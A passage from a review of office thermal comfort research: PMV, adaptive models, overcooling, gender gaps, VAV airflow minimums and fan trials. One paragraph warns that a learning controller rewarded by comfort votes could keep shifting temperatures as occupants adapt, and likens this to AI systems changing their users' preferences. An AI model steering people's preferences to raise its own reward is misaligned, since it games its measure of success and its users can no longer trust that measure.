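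Each worker's model began with a standard range of comfortable conditions and changed with every complaint. The system then searched for setpoints that would bring each desk close to its occupant's estimated ideal. Laftchiev and colleagues calculate that it could get within 0.5 °C on average. This is possible because several units in a large room can keep different desks at different temperatures, whereas no single temperature could suit both Ana and Carla that closely. Because the target was the system's own estimate of what each worker wanted, the result measures its control of temperature more than it measures comfort.

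Martinez-Alcaraz, de la Barra and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Building Controls Based on Individual Thermal Preferences for Energy Efficiency*, sorted 230 European office workers into three types according to whether their preference votes, on average, favoured cooler conditions, no change or warmer conditions. The sorting took no account of room temperature, so someone who worked in a hot office could be classed as preferring the cold. They then simulated an office in Amsterdam with one person of each type and compared three ways of running it. The comfort score is the predicted probability that people want no change, as a percentage of the highest probability achievable by changing the temperature.

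| Control | Winter comfort | Winter energy (kWh per occupied hour) | Summer comfort | Summer energy (kWh per occupied hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 19 °C in winter, 24 °C in summer | 45% | 1.01 | 78% | 0.42 |
| One blended target for all three | 76% | 1.46 | 76% | 0.51 |
| Target adapted to whoever is present | 82% | 1.53 | 82% | 0.48 |

The blended target suited the person who liked cool conditions almost perfectly, while the others did most of the compromising. In summer, it did slightly worse than a fixed 24 °C target and used about a fifth more energy. Learning people's preferences therefore had no benefit in summer once the controller had merged them into one target.

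Adapting to whoever was present did better, partly because each person was there for less than half of the occupied time. When someone was alone, the controller could give them exactly what their model predicted they wanted. The gain would be smaller in an office where everyone works the same hours. As in the RL experiment, the same models guided the controller and scored its performance, and they predicted actual votes with an accuracy of only 0.65.

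### Giving each person a control

All of these rules assume that one temperature must suit everyone. The easiest way around this is for people to adjust their clothing. The Conversation's *Why is it so cold in here* argues that choosing clothes to suit the room would solve the conflict between men and women in the same office. If Carla adds 0.5 clo, her ideal falls by about 3 °C to 23 °C. The mean and the median are then both 22 °C, and nobody is more than a degree from their ideal. This works only if the dress code allows it and Carla is willing to make all the adjustments.

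In offices without assigned desks, another option is to keep different zones at different temperatures and let people choose where to sit, as Williams and colleagues suggest. Desk fans, heated chairs and similar devices, like those in the chamber experiment de Dear and colleagues describe, go further by changing the conditions around one person.

*The effects of a novel personal comfort system on thermal comfort* found that people wanted less change in their surroundings when they had such a system. At room temperatures of 21 and 23 °C, their preference votes also varied significantly less, so the devices reduced disagreement as well as discomfort. Preference votes don't measure satisfaction directly, however.

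The study compares two participants who used similar amounts of heating when the room was between 17 and 21 °C but chose quite different settings between 21 and 25 °C. Two people are only an illustration, but thermal sensation also varied more across the whole group near neutral. Everyone can agree to turn up the heating in a cold room, but some people want more heat and others want less near neutral, which is where a controller that targets a PMV of zero is meant to keep the room.

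The benefit may come partly from having control over the heating. *Thermostat wars*, a study of disagreements over household heating and cooling, cites research in which perceived control over temperature was among the strongest predictors of comfort. To separate the effect of control from that of the heating itself, researchers would have to give people the same local heating with and without the ability to adjust it. Bogatu and colleagues are developing a system in which a personal comfort model runs the device automatically. If control itself makes people more comfortable, such a system could lose some of the benefit even when it chooses the right temperature.

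## Do comfort preferences depend on climate, building and experience?

A personal comfort model can learn what Ana wants this month, but it may no longer be right after two summers in a colder building if her preferences change. De Dear and colleagues recall that Fanger held PMV could be used anywhere in the world without modification. That view allows for little change in people's preferences with experience.

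Evidence against this view came from Charles Webb, a physicist at Britain's Building Research Station, who had surveyed people in Singapore, northern India, Iraq and Britain. People in Britain felt neither warm nor cool at room temperatures in the high teens or low twenties (°C), while people in Baghdad in summer felt that way in the mid-thirties. After Webb retired, Michael Humphreys and Fergus Nicol analysed his roughly 40,000 measurements and concluded that people become comfortable at roughly the temperatures they are used to. Humphreys (2022) recalls in *Creating Adaptive Thermal Comfort* that attendees at a 1972 conference were incredulous, probably because nearly all the evidence was Webb's.

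Humphreys then collected every field study he could find. His first review covered 36 studies, in which people had found comfort across a range of more than 13 °C (de Dear and Brager, 1998, *Developing an adaptive model of thermal comfort and preference*). By 1978 he had more than 200,000 records (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Evolution and performance analysis of adaptive thermal comfort models*). The correlation between comfort temperature and monthly outdoor temperature was 0.97 in buildings that were neither heated nor cooled during the survey, and 0.72 in the rest. Humphreys later concluded that the weather mattered mainly because it set the indoor temperature, to which people had adapted.

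### Behaviour, physiology and expectation

De Dear and Brager distinguish three kinds of adaptation. Behavioural adaptation changes the body's heat balance, for example when someone takes off a jacket, opens a window or has a siesta. In physiological adaptation, the body responds differently after long exposure to heat or cold. In psychological adaptation, past experience and expectations change how a person reacts to the same conditions, without changing the heat balance.

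PMV can allow for the first kind if someone measures clothing and air speed. It has no input for the third.

Physiological acclimatization probably has little effect on comfort preferences in offices. Fanger let people, one at a time, control the temperature of a climate chamber. Winter swimmers, workers from a refrigerated storeroom and long-term residents of the tropics all chose about the same temperature as the control groups. De Dear later got similar results with students in Singapore. After a five-day heat wave in New Haven, Connecticut, people who were exercising preferred a higher temperature than before, but people at rest showed no significant change.

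Clothing clearly matters, but people adjust it slowly. Humphreys found that people changed what they wore very little within a day and much more from week to week, and that these changes lagged behind the temperature. They also accepted some discomfort to dress as others expected.

### What the 160 buildings showed

In the mid-1990s ASHRAE commissioned de Dear and Brager to test these ideas on good field data. They gathered about 21,000 sets of votes and measurements from 160 buildings on four continents. For each building they fitted a line relating the average vote to the indoor temperature, and took the temperature where the line crossed zero as neutral.

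| | Centrally air-conditioned or heated | Naturally ventilated |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings with a statistically significant line | 63 of 109 | 36 of 44 |
| Change in average vote per °C | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Width of the range acceptable to 80% | 4.1 °C | 6.9 °C |
| Neutral temperatures | about 21 to 25 °C | about 20 to 27 °C |

The neutral temperature rose with the outdoor temperature in both groups, but more than twice as steeply in the naturally ventilated buildings.

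PMV accounted for the adaptation in the centrally controlled buildings once its inputs included the correct clothing, chairs and air speeds, but it accounted for only part of the adaptation in the naturally ventilated ones. Occupants there wore about 0.1 clo less for every 2 °C of extra warmth indoors. According to Itard and Bluyssen's figures, this offsets only 0.6 °C of the 2 °C. Air speeds also rose, but the temperatures people found best in warm climates were still higher than PMV predicted. In *Adaptive Thermal Comfort in Natural and Hybrid Ventilation*, de Dear suggests that people who know their building has no air conditioning relax their expectations. This is plausible, and it was the best available explanation for the difference that the physical variables did not explain, but the project did not measure expectations.

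De Dear and Brager also compared the neutral temperature with the preferred temperature, at which people least wanted a change. In centrally controlled buildings, people in very cold climates preferred to be about 1 °C warmer than neutral, and people in hot climates about 1 °C cooler. After correcting for this difference, the preferred temperature varied by less than 2 °C across outdoor climates that differed by about 40 °C. So part of the apparent adaptation in those buildings was a difference in what "neutral" meant to people. They found no significant difference of this kind in naturally ventilated buildings.

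### The adaptive line in Standard 55

ASHRAE added an adaptive method to Standard 55 in 2004. Its comfort temperature is

$$T_{\text{comfort}} = 0.31\,T_{\text{out}} + 17.8$$

where $T_{\text{out}}$ is the average outdoor temperature, in °C, over the previous 7 to 30 days. The range meant to satisfy 80% of people extends 3.5 °C either side.

| Average outdoor temperature | Comfort temperature | 80% range |
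|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 22.5 °C | 19.0 to 26.0 °C |
| 30 °C | 27.1 °C | 23.6 to 30.6 °C |

A room at 30 °C therefore passes in the second case. For someone sitting still in clothing with 0.6 clo of insulation, PMV at that temperature is 1.58, which corresponds to a predicted 55% of people dissatisfied (PPD).

The method applies to naturally ventilated spaces that occupants control, mainly by opening windows, when the average outdoor temperature is between 10 and 33.5 °C. As of the 2017 edition, it excluded any building with a mechanical cooling system. Parkinson, de Dear and Brager (2020), in *Nudging the Adaptive Thermal Comfort Model*, argue that this is too strict, because they found nearly the same relationship in 22 buildings that have both air conditioning and windows that open.

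Few of the surveys asked whether conditions were acceptable, and in those that did, about 80% of people said yes whether or not their building met the existing standard. De Dear and Brager therefore set the width of the band using Fanger's PPD, which predicts that 20% of people are dissatisfied when the average vote is 0.85 from neutral. They calculated how far the temperature could move before the average vote reached that point. In 2017 ASHRAE dropped PPD from the standard but kept the adaptive method's band, which was derived from it.

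Parkinson and colleagues repeated the original analysis on 60,321 office records, a quarter of them from the original database. The slope was 0.28, close to the 0.31 in the standard, but the line was higher. It put the neutral temperature at 23.9 °C for an outdoor average of 15 °C and at 28.1 °C for an outdoor average of 30 °C. Much of the difference from the standard seems to come from Asian buildings, where people felt neutral at temperatures 1 to 2 °C higher than Westerners did in similar weather.

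### The case against the adaptive model

The line's only input is outdoor air temperature, so it gives the same answer for a humid room with still air and a dry one with a fan. De Dear and Brager's proposal used an outdoor index that included humidity, but ASHRAE replaced it with air temperature to make the method easier to use. *The influence of relative humidity on adaptive thermal comfort* reports that humidity affects thermal comfort, based on 63 field studies and detailed data from 39 naturally ventilated buildings. Yao and colleagues add that the method gives engineers little guidance on what air speed or humidity to design for.

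The relationship also varies considerably from place to place. In the American and European standards, the comfort range rises by about a third of a degree for each degree the outdoor temperature rises. In the Chinese standard, its limits rise by 0.73 to 0.91 of a degree. Yao and colleagues conclude that these relationships are very sensitive to location, climate and even the building.

The European line comes from a project with only 1,449 votes from unheated and uncooled offices, too few to fit a line for each building. The researchers instead assumed that sensation changes by 0.5 points per degree. Under this assumption, someone who votes "slightly warm" at 28 °C has a comfort temperature of 26 °C. PMV implies about 0.29 points per degree for summer office clothes, which would give 24.5 °C. A higher assumed sensitivity moves each person's estimated comfort temperature closer to the temperature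 of the room they are in, so this assumption favours the adaptive theory.

ASHRAE's handbook chapter *Thermal Comfort* states that, in chamber experiments, people around the world choose very similar temperatures when clothing, activity, humidity and air movement are similar. A critic could therefore accept all the field data and still argue that people want the same thing everywhere. Field results would differ because people in hot countries dress lightly, sit in a breeze, move less and describe the result in different words.

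That probably accounts for a large part of the effect. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced air temperature with standard effective temperature, which allows for clothing, humidity and air speed, the slope in naturally ventilated buildings fell from 0.28 to 0.18, so the heat balance explained about a third of it. Some of the rest could be due to people moving more slowly in hot weather. These surveys would miss that, because nearly all researchers take activity levels from the same table. But a chamber also removes the things that adaptive researchers think matter, such as people's knowledge of what their own office is usually like. The similar choices people make there are therefore good evidence against physiological adaptation but much weaker evidence against an effect of expectation.

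### Fanger's repair

Fanger accepted part of the criticism. With Jørn Toftum, he wrote that people in warm climates may find buildings without air conditioning less hot than PMV predicts, mainly because they expect less and partly because engineers overestimate their activity. Fanger and Toftum (2002), in *Extension of the PMV model to non-air-conditioned buildings in warm climates*, therefore lower the metabolic rate and multiply the result by an expectancy factor $e$:

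$$\text{PMV}_{\text{extended}} = e \times \text{PMV}$$

The factor lies between 0.5 and 1. It is close to 1 where air conditioning is common and hot weather is brief, and close to 0.5 where hot weather lasts all year and few buildings have air conditioning. A factor of 0.5 reduces a PMV of 2 to 1, which lowers PPD from 77% to 26%.

Fanger and Toftum report that their corrected model agrees well with field studies on three continents. These seem to be the studies they built it from, since the 3,200 observations they used came from Bangkok, Singapore, Athens and Brisbane, which are also on three continents. Yao and colleagues later tested the model on ASHRAE's databases. It was among the best models in hot parts of India and in a humid subtropical climate, but in mild oceanic climates it predicted, at every temperature, that people would feel cooler than they reported.

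The factor $e$ mostly corrects for PMV's error without explaining it. Nobody asked the occupants what they expected, and the value of $e$ depends on the region. Causes other than low expectations would also produce a factor below 1. In the world data, which include many air-conditioned buildings, the average vote rises by only 0.41 for each unit of PMV, and errors in clothing and activity can flatten this relationship just as low expectations can.

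The expectancy factor $e$ also cannot move the neutral temperature, because zero multiplied by $e$ is still zero. The field studies found that the neutral temperature does move, and any such shift would have to come from the lower metabolic rate. The adaptive line gives a controller a new target in hot weather, whereas the expectancy factor leaves the target where it was and reduces the penalty for missing it.

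Adaptive PMV, a later correction, has a coefficient that researchers fit to the votes of the people they are studying. It is part of the Chinese standard and often predicts well. But Yao and colleagues list fitted values from −5.76 in Seoul offices to 1.07 in Guangzhou homes. A coefficient that varies this much is useful for describing a local population but doesn't explain much.

### Control over the room, and the colour of its light

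A regional factor doesn't account for differences between people in the same building. Brager and colleagues recorded the conditions at each desk in a naturally ventilated office in Berkeley and surveyed the workers online. De Dear and colleagues report that workers with more control over the windows gave significantly different answers from those with less, although temperatures, clothing and activity were the same. This is fairly direct evidence that control changes how people judge a room. It isn't conclusive, because people with window seats also get the view and, unless desks were assigned at random, may differ in other ways.

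Similar effects appear in air-conditioned buildings. A reanalysis of three field studies found that people who felt they had more control were more comfortable, though being comfortable may also make people feel in control. In six Japanese office buildings, where occupants had more control than is usual with central air conditioning, the comfort temperature changed with the weather at a rate about halfway between those of de Dear and Brager's two lines. The type of cooling system may therefore matter less than how much control it gives people. An automatic controller that takes over windows and thermostats from occupants could make people less tolerant of its mistakes.

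Lighting can also influence thermal comfort. At Penn State, Julian Wang and colleagues put five women and five men, aged 18 to 35, in a mock office cubicle inside a climate chamber and slowly raised and lowered the temperature from about 24 °C (76 °F). In separate sessions, the participants sat under two white lights that looked identical, one with more blue in its spectrum and one with more red. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *Subtle white light changes make indoor rooms feel cooler or warmer* that they tolerated air about 0.7 °C (1.3 °F) warmer under the bluer light and that the redder light made them feel warmer.

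This result is exploratory because the study had ten participants. The 0.7 °C effect is about half the width of ISO's category A for a typist in summer clothes and, if it holds up, comes from something that is not among PMV's six inputs.

### Does exposure change what people want?

Suppose a company installs air conditioning and, five years later, its staff complain whenever the office reaches 26 °C. They may now prefer a lower temperature. They may have the same ideal temperature as before but tolerate departures from it less. Or the people who liked warm rooms may have left, without any individual changing. The controller's target temperature should change only in the first case.

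De Dear and Brager's literature review describes people in large, air-conditioned open-plan offices with little personal control, who had come to expect cool, uniform temperatures and soon became critical when they didn't get them. This seems to fit the narrower range of temperatures that 80% of occupants found acceptable in air-conditioned buildings, which was 4.1 °C wide compared with 6.9 °C in naturally ventilated ones.

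Those ranges can also be read another way, because they depend on how quickly votes change with temperature. In a naturally ventilated building, people open windows and change clothes as the weather warms, so their votes change less with each degree even if they are no more tolerant than anyone else. De Dear and colleagues explain that the 0.5 points per degree the European researchers assumed is meant to be the sensitivity of people who do not adapt. De Dear and Brager found almost exactly that value in air-conditioned buildings. Perhaps people in those buildings are no fussier and simply have fewer ways to adjust.

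Self-selection is just as hard to exclude. Yao and colleagues summarise a study in which experienced workers at a hot, humid cotton mill in Henan, China, tolerated extreme conditions better than new interns. The experienced workers may have got used to the heat, or those who couldn't stand it may have quit.

Comparing people over time handles this problem better. Yao and colleagues note that in similar indoor conditions, people usually feel neutral at a higher temperature in autumn, after a hot summer, than in spring, after a cold winter. An office's staff is unlikely to change much in a few months, so differences between people probably don't explain the shift, although people may still be wearing last season's clothes.

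Migration within China allows a comparison over longer periods, because northern cities have district heating in winter and most southern ones do not. Luo and colleagues studied people who had moved between the two, and Parkinson and colleagues cite that 2018 study as showing that indoor exposure can largely shape what people expect of a room. Studying migrants gives better evidence than comparing two separate populations, since migrants carry their old experience into a new climate. But migrants choose to move, so they may differ from people who stay. An expectation also isn't quite a preference, since someone can stop expecting a warm bedroom and still want one.

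So exposure probably does change people's judgements, but how much of this is a change in what they want remains uncertain.

### A controller that creates its own demand

Parkinson and colleagues also compared each building's neutral temperature with its average indoor temperature. The two were nearly the same in buildings with air conditioning, natural ventilation or both, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 or more. They conclude that people adapt to recent indoor temperatures in every kind of building, and that air-conditioned offices seem different only because their temperatures hardly vary.

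If comfort preferences depend on experience, people in an office that a controller holds at 22 °C will come to feel neutral at 22 °C, and their comfort votes will seem to justify the setpoint. The votes would be an unreliable check on the controller because the controller influences them.

How serious this is depends on how completely people adapt. Suppose the staff would feel neutral at 25 °C in July if they had never worked in a cold office, and exposure moves their neutral temperature $N$ a fraction $k$ of the way towards the room temperature $T$:

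$$N = 25 + k\,(T - 25)$$

With the room at 22 °C and $k = 0.5$, occupants feel neutral at 23.5 °C. If the controller moves the room to 23.5 °C and surveys them again after they have adapted, their neutral temperature will be 24.25 °C, and further rounds will bring it close to 25 °C. With $k = 0.9$, the neutral temperature in the first survey is only 0.3 °C above the room temperature, a difference most managers would ignore. With $k = 1$, occupants feel neutral at 22 °C, and they would have felt neutral at 27 °C if the room had been kept at that temperature instead.

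There are reasons to think that $k$ is lower than the value close to 1 suggested by the near-perfect match between neutral and indoor temperatures. De Dear and Brager found correlations of only 0.5 to 0.6 between the two, equivalent to an $R^2$ of 0.25 to 0.36. Preferences can also affect indoor temperatures, because people who control a room, or complain to someone who does, will bring it towards the temperature they already like. And many people in cold offices haven't adapted. Parkinson and colleagues report that 61% of users in US government buildings felt too cold, and that operators kept many of these buildings well below the recommended summer temperature.

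There are hints of a slower version of the loop across decades. In the 1930s, workers in English light industry were most comfortable in winter at about 18 °C. Humphreys compared ASHRAE's 1998 database with older surveys and found that the relationship between outdoor temperature and the indoor temperature people felt neutral at had not changed in unheated, naturally ventilated buildings. But in heated and air-conditioned buildings, the neutral temperature when it was near freezing outside was about 2 °C higher than before. People may have come to want warmer rooms because heating improved, or they may have started wearing thinner clothes because the rooms were warmer. Either way, an engineer who treated the newer figure as a fixed human need would be designing partly for the effects of earlier heating systems.

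Parkinson and colleagues decline to derive a summer target from their own data on votes in air-conditioned buildings, because the occupants had adapted to overcooling. Offices in the United States and Australia are typically at about 22 °C all year, while the middle of ASHRAE's comfort zone for summer clothes is about 25.5 °C. They instead use that zone, which comes from PMV, to recommend setpoints of 24 to 27 °C. This choice is surprising from three leading advocates of the adaptive model, but it is sensible because PMV's neutral point comes from chamber experiments, so today's thermostat settings can't have influenced it.

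One proposal is to raise the temperature in small steps over a couple of weeks, so that people have time to adjust. In simulations of an American office building, each degree added to the allowed temperature range cut energy use for heating, cooling and ventilation by roughly 7 to 15%. Reducing overcooling is easy to defend when so many people are cold. But a controller rewarded for both comfort votes and energy savings could learn the same method and keep raising the temperature past 25.5 °C for as long as people kept adapting. Formal work on AI systems that can change their users' preferences addresses the same problem of whether to count the preferences people had before the change or the ones they have afterwards.

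## What happened in offices run to comfort standards?

ASHRAE's standard aims to satisfy at least 80% of a building's occupants, but surveys suggest that few offices achieve this. *Air quality and thermal comfort in office buildings* (Huizenga, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2006) analysed 34,169 survey responses from 215 office buildings, most of them in the United States and the rest in Canada and Finland. Only 11% of the buildings had at least 80% of their occupants satisfied with the temperature. On average, 59% of a building's occupants were satisfied.

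The responses came from a web questionnaire that the Center for the Built Environment at the University of California, Berkeley, has run since 2000. It asks people how satisfied they are with the temperature in their workspace, on a scale from −3 (very dissatisfied) to +3 (very satisfied). Huizenga and colleagues counted people who answered 0 as satisfied. Only 39% of people gave a positive score, fewer than the 42% who gave a negative one.

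Karmann, Schiavon and Arens (2018), in *Percentage of commercial buildings showing at least 80% occupant satisfied*, tried three definitions on a later version of the same database, with 52,980 people in 351 buildings:

| Votes counted as satisfied | Share of people | Buildings that reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly satisfied or better | 38% | 2% |
| Neutral or better | 57% | 8% |
| Slightly dissatisfied or better | 73% | 22% or 33% (the paper gives both) |

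The last definition comes from the main text of the 2017 edition of Standard 55, although it looks like a mistake. The 2013 edition had set the cutoff at neutral. ASHRAE's change greatly improved the results for the same buildings at the same temperatures, but most still fell short of 80%.

Occupants were still complaining in 2021, when *Lessons learned from 20 years of CBE's occupant surveys* (Graham, Parkinson and Schiavon, 2021) reported that 39% were dissatisfied with the temperature. Only sound privacy did worse. The database by then held more than 90,000 responses from about 900 buildings. These analyses all draw on that one growing database, so they don't independently confirm each other. *Occupant satisfaction with the indoor environment in seven commercial buildings in Singapore*, a separate survey of 666 people in certified green buildings, found that 30% were dissatisfied with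 the temperature.

The low Berkeley scores don't necessarily mean that the standard has failed. The 80% target applies to predictions made during design and to whether people find conditions acceptable at a given moment, whereas the Berkeley question is about the workplace in general, and people may answer it with their worst days in mind. The questionnaire also doesn't record the temperature, so a low score could come from a bad standard or from a building that doesn't meet a good one. Haghighat and Donnini, in *Impact of psycho-social factors on perception of the indoor air environment*, had both measurements and questionnaires from 12 office buildings. Almost all the measurements met ASHRAE's comfort standard, but over 32% of people found the thermal environment unsatisfactory, so compliance alone doesn't guarantee that 80% will be satisfied.

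Control may matter as much as temperature. People in Huizenga and colleagues' data complained most often that their area was hotter or colder than other areas, that they couldn't get at the thermostat, and that other people adjusted it. Among people with a thermostat, 76% were satisfied, compared with 56% of those without one, and the difference remained significant after allowing for gender and type of office. People with portable heaters were less satisfied than people without them (44% against 59%), presumably because the cold had made them bring a heater.

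### Cold offices in summer

In *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort*, Parkinson, Schiavon and colleagues (2021) analyzed 38,851 responses to the Berkeley survey from 435 offices in the United States. The 38% of respondents who were dissatisfied with the temperature then said whether they were too hot or too cold in winter and in summer. "Too cold" was the more common answer for both seasons, and most people gave the same answer for both.

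Women made up nearly two-thirds of the dissatisfied workers. The odds that a woman was dissatisfied were 1.8 times the odds for a man, so if 30% of men were dissatisfied, about 43% of women would be. The gap was widest for complaints of cold in summer, only 24% of which came from men. 42% of women said the temperature interfered with their work, compared with 29% of men. Among the dissatisfied, a third of the men thought there was too little air movement, while a third of the women thought there was too much.

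The second dataset is 16,791 Twitter posts from 2010 to 2019. Parkinson and colleagues searched for "cold" or "freezing" together with "office", "desk" or "building", and kept posts with a location in the United States. They guessed each user's gender from their name. About 66% of the posts came from women, who make up an estimated 55% of American Twitter users. Both sexes complained most in January, but women's complaints rose again in summer while men's didn't. Many posts, especially in the South, were written on days when the local average temperature was above 20 °C.

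The posts can't show whether heat is a smaller problem, because the search looked only for cold. That claim depends on the Berkeley survey, where the evidence for summer is weaker. In Huizenga and colleagues' earlier data, 5,546 dissatisfied people were often too hot in warm weather and 5,450 were often too cold. The surveyed buildings are also not a random sample, and 45% of Parkinson and colleagues' responses came from California. Still, even a near tie is odd, because air conditioning is meant to keep people from being too hot in summer, and in these offices it seems to have made about as many people too cold as were too hot.

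### Did the index make the offices cold?

Parkinson and colleagues write that they can't determine the precise reasons for the overcooling from their data. They suspect both PMV, which tends to overestimate discomfort in warm conditions, and the way people design and run air conditioning. Of these, only an error in PMV would be a fault of the proxy.

Cheung and colleagues found that far fewer people object to conditions PMV rates as warm than PPD predicts, so a manager who trusts PPD may be too reluctant to let a room warm up.

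But that fear can't explain an office at 22 °C in July, because such an office is also too cold by the index for a typist in summer clothes. In Brager's San Francisco offices, following PMV would have made the rooms too warm. The standard also recommends rooms about 1.5 °C warmer in summer than in winter, whereas Parkinson and colleagues cite research showing that American offices are cooler in summer, so whoever sets these thermostats isn't following the index.

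The exception is when a manager uses the formula incorrectly by entering winter clothing all year, which makes the same office look nearly perfect.

That leaves errors in operation and equipment. Managers may set thermostats below the recommended range. Cooling equipment may be too big to run at low output when there is little heat to remove. In humid climates, systems chill air to remove moisture and may send it into rooms while it is still too cold. The best-tested explanation is a setting unfamiliar to most office workers.

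### The minimum airflow

Many American offices have variable air volume (VAV) systems. In *Genie*, Balaji, Koh and colleagues (2016) describe the one in their own university building. A central unit sends cool air to boxes in the ceiling, each serving one zone. When a zone needs less cooling, a damper in its box closes partway. If the zone gets too cold, the box reheats the air before releasing it. A zone may contain several offices but has only one thermostat, so if the room with the thermostat is full of computers, the room next door gets cooling it doesn't need.

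The damper can't close completely, because people need fresh air. That usually takes about 10% of the maximum airflow, but engineers commonly set the minimum at 20 to 50%, according to *Eliminating overcooling discomfort while saving energy* (Paliaga, Hoyt and colleagues, 2019). With little research to support them, engineers feared that at low flow the cold air would drop onto people's heads, fresh air would mix poorly and the boxes would become hard to control.

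A simple calculation shows what a high minimum does. Suppose that on the hottest day, air supplied at 13 °C at full flow keeps a room at 24 °C. If all the heat leaves with the air, then on other days the room settles at

$$T = 13 + 11 \times \frac{q}{f}$$

where $q$ is the heat to be removed and $f$ is the airflow, each as a fraction of its value on the hottest day. On a mild day with $q = 0.2$, the damper needs to close to 20% to keep the room at 24 °C. If it has to stop at 30%, the room falls to 20.3 °C, or until the box starts reheating the air. The system is then paying to cool air and to heat it again, and the occupants are still cold. Turning the cooling setpoint up to 26 °C wouldn't help, because the damper is already as far closed as it can go.

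*Thermal and air quality acceptability in buildings that reduce energy* (Arens, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) reports an ASHRAE-funded trial of lower airflow minimums in Yahoo's offices in Sunnyvale, California, and in 800 Ferry, a county office building in nearby Martinez. The researchers lowered the minimum from about 30% to between 10 and 15% by editing the control software, with no new equipment. Before and after the change, about 515 people answered short questionnaires on how they felt at that moment, roughly 10,500 times in all.

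| Survey | Dissatisfied with high minimum | Dissatisfied with low minimum | Rise in average air temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, warm season | 19.8% | 10.5% | 0.3 °C |
| 800 Ferry, warm season | 21.7% | 11.5% | 1.2 °C |
| Yahoo, cool season | 9.3% | 9.4% | 0.4 °C |

Arens and colleagues had expected only that lower airflow would do no harm, and the halving of warm-season dissatisfaction surprised them. The old fears also turned out to be wrong in these buildings. People noticed *more* air movement at the high setting, and dissatisfaction with air quality in the warm season fell by 32% at Yahoo and 62% at 800 Ferry. (In a laboratory, ceiling diffusers mixed the air well at 10% flow, but diffusers on a side wall or in a room without a ceiling did worse.)

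The change also saved energy. Arens and colleagues metered the buildings and estimated the savings over a full year. At Yahoo, gas use fell by 12.2% and electricity for cooling and fans by 13.5%. At 800 Ferry, gas use fell by 6.1%, cooling energy by 28.8% and supply fan energy by 42.6%.

The size of the comfort effect is less certain than the table suggests. In both warm-season surveys the high minimum came first, in late September and early October, and the low minimum followed, so cooler weather might have reduced complaints even without the lower minimum. One Yahoo worker had written that "the warmer it gets outside, the more the air conditioner makes it cold", and another noticed on October 3, a week before the switch, that the cold air was blowing less strongly on the first cool day. The temperatures are another reason for doubt, because Yahoo's offices warmed slightly more in the cool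 season, when dissatisfaction didn't change, than in the warm season, when it halved. Perhaps a few very cold rooms don't show up in the averages, or perhaps people were glad to have less cold air blowing on them.

Yahoo's buildings, which normally run with the low minimum airflow setting, provide further evidence in its favour. In the Berkeley database, they ranked in the 89th percentile for satisfaction with temperature, but only the 60th for satisfaction with the building as a whole. So high minimums probably cause a good deal of overcooling in VAV buildings, even if lowering them doesn't always halve the complaints.

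### Warmer rooms with fans

Two trials in Singapore changed the setpoint. *Thermal comfort and self-reported productivity in an office with ceiling fans* (Lipczynska, Schiavon and Graham, 2018) reports on a six-week study of 15 employees of the engineering company Bosch. The staff worked at 23 °C without fans, as is typical in Singapore, and at 26 °C with ceiling fans that they controlled in small groups. A questionnaire appeared on their screens up to five times a day.

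At 23 °C, staff rated the conditions acceptable in 59% of responses and wanted to be warmer in 63%. At 26 °C with fans, acceptability rose to 91%. Lipczynska and colleagues also turned off the room's cooling units, leaving only the ventilation and fans running. The temperature then averaged about 27 °C and sometimes passed 28 °C. Acceptability fell to 77%, and the staff asked to end that part of the experiment early. Self-reported productivity hardly changed between the three conditions.

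The trial favoured 26 °C in one respect, because the office had used that temperature with fans before the experiment and the staff had adapted to it. The statistical tests also relied on computer-generated responses, added to even out the numbers, which make the results look more certain than a sample of 15 people can justify. Metered electricity for the cooling units' fans and the ceiling fans fell by about a third, but a data fault left only two days of readings at 23 °C and seven at 26 °C.

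*Energy savings and thermal comfort in a zero energy office building* reports a better-designed trial. Over 11 weeks, 35 people alternated between 24 °C without fans and 26.5 °C with ceiling and desk fans. With the warmer setting and fans, energy use fell by 32%, and the share of people who wanted to be warmer fell from 33% to 9%. Satisfaction didn't improve, but only 7% had been dissatisfied to begin with, so the satisfaction survey missed most of the people who had wanted a warmer room.

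Both trials changed the temperature and the fans together, so they can't show how much each contributed. The wish for more warmth at 23 and 24 °C is good evidence that those rooms were too cold, whatever effect the fans had. It also fits Fanger's index, which in this case was a better guide than the usual setpoint. His diagrams give an ideal of 26.5 °C for a seated office worker in 0.5 clo, and the Bosch staff, in about 0.57 clo, felt neutral at 26 °C with a light breeze.

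Raising the temperature doesn't help everywhere. In 2005 the Japanese government began its Cool Biz campaign, which recommended keeping offices at 28 °C in summer instead of the usual 25 °C. Most companies followed the advice, but *Model for Thermal Comfort and Energy Saving Based on Individual Sensation Estimation* (Lopez, Aoki and colleagues, 2020) cites several surveys that found more dissatisfaction and lower productivity. Japanese offices were already close to the temperature that suited the Bosch staff, so there was little overcooling to correct.

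### Does a tighter band satisfy more people?

A building can keep its temperature steady at the wrong value. Temperatures in Yahoo's offices varied little in the warm season, but with the high minimum, occupants reported dissatisfaction in about a fifth of their votes.

In 2010 Arens and colleagues used databases of field surveys to test whether "class A" buildings, which stay within ISO's narrowest category, satisfy people more. They found that occupants rated class A conditions no more acceptable than those in the wider classes B and C. Carlucci and colleagues cite this analysis when they argue that people can't feel the difference.

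The result makes sense if people's ideal temperatures vary more than the room's temperature does. For a typist in summer clothes, the class A band is about 1.3 °C wide and the class B band about 3.3 °C. Suppose that the occupants' ideal temperatures have a standard deviation of 2 °C and that the room spends equal time at every temperature in a band centred on their average ideal. The typical (root mean square) difference between a person's ideal and the room temperature is then 2.2 °C in class B and 2.0 °C in class A, so the tighter control brings people only 0.2 °C closer to what they want. If the band is centred 2 °C too low, moving it helps far more than narrowing it.

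Keeping a building within the narrower temperature range takes much more energy than the benefit justifies. A thermostat usually has a heating setpoint and a higher cooling setpoint, and the room needs neither heating nor cooling between them. Hoyt, Arens and Zhang explain in *Extending air temperature setpoints* (2014) that the airflow can also drop to its minimum in that range. In simulations of an American office building, each extra degree saved 7 to 15% of the energy for heating, cooling and ventilation. At that rate, the extra 2 °C in class B would save roughly 14 to 30%. Carlucci and colleagues cite a similar estimate.

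However, widening the band downwards can make a cold room colder. In the earlier example, the high minimum airflow would cool the room to 20.3 °C if the box didn't reheat the air, but the heating setpoint keeps it at 21 °C. If the manager lowered that setpoint to 19 °C to save gas, the room would fall to 20.3 °C on a summer day, when the people inside were already cold. The manager should reduce the minimum airflow first, or widen the band only upwards.

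## What do learning controllers do when a comfort index is their reward?

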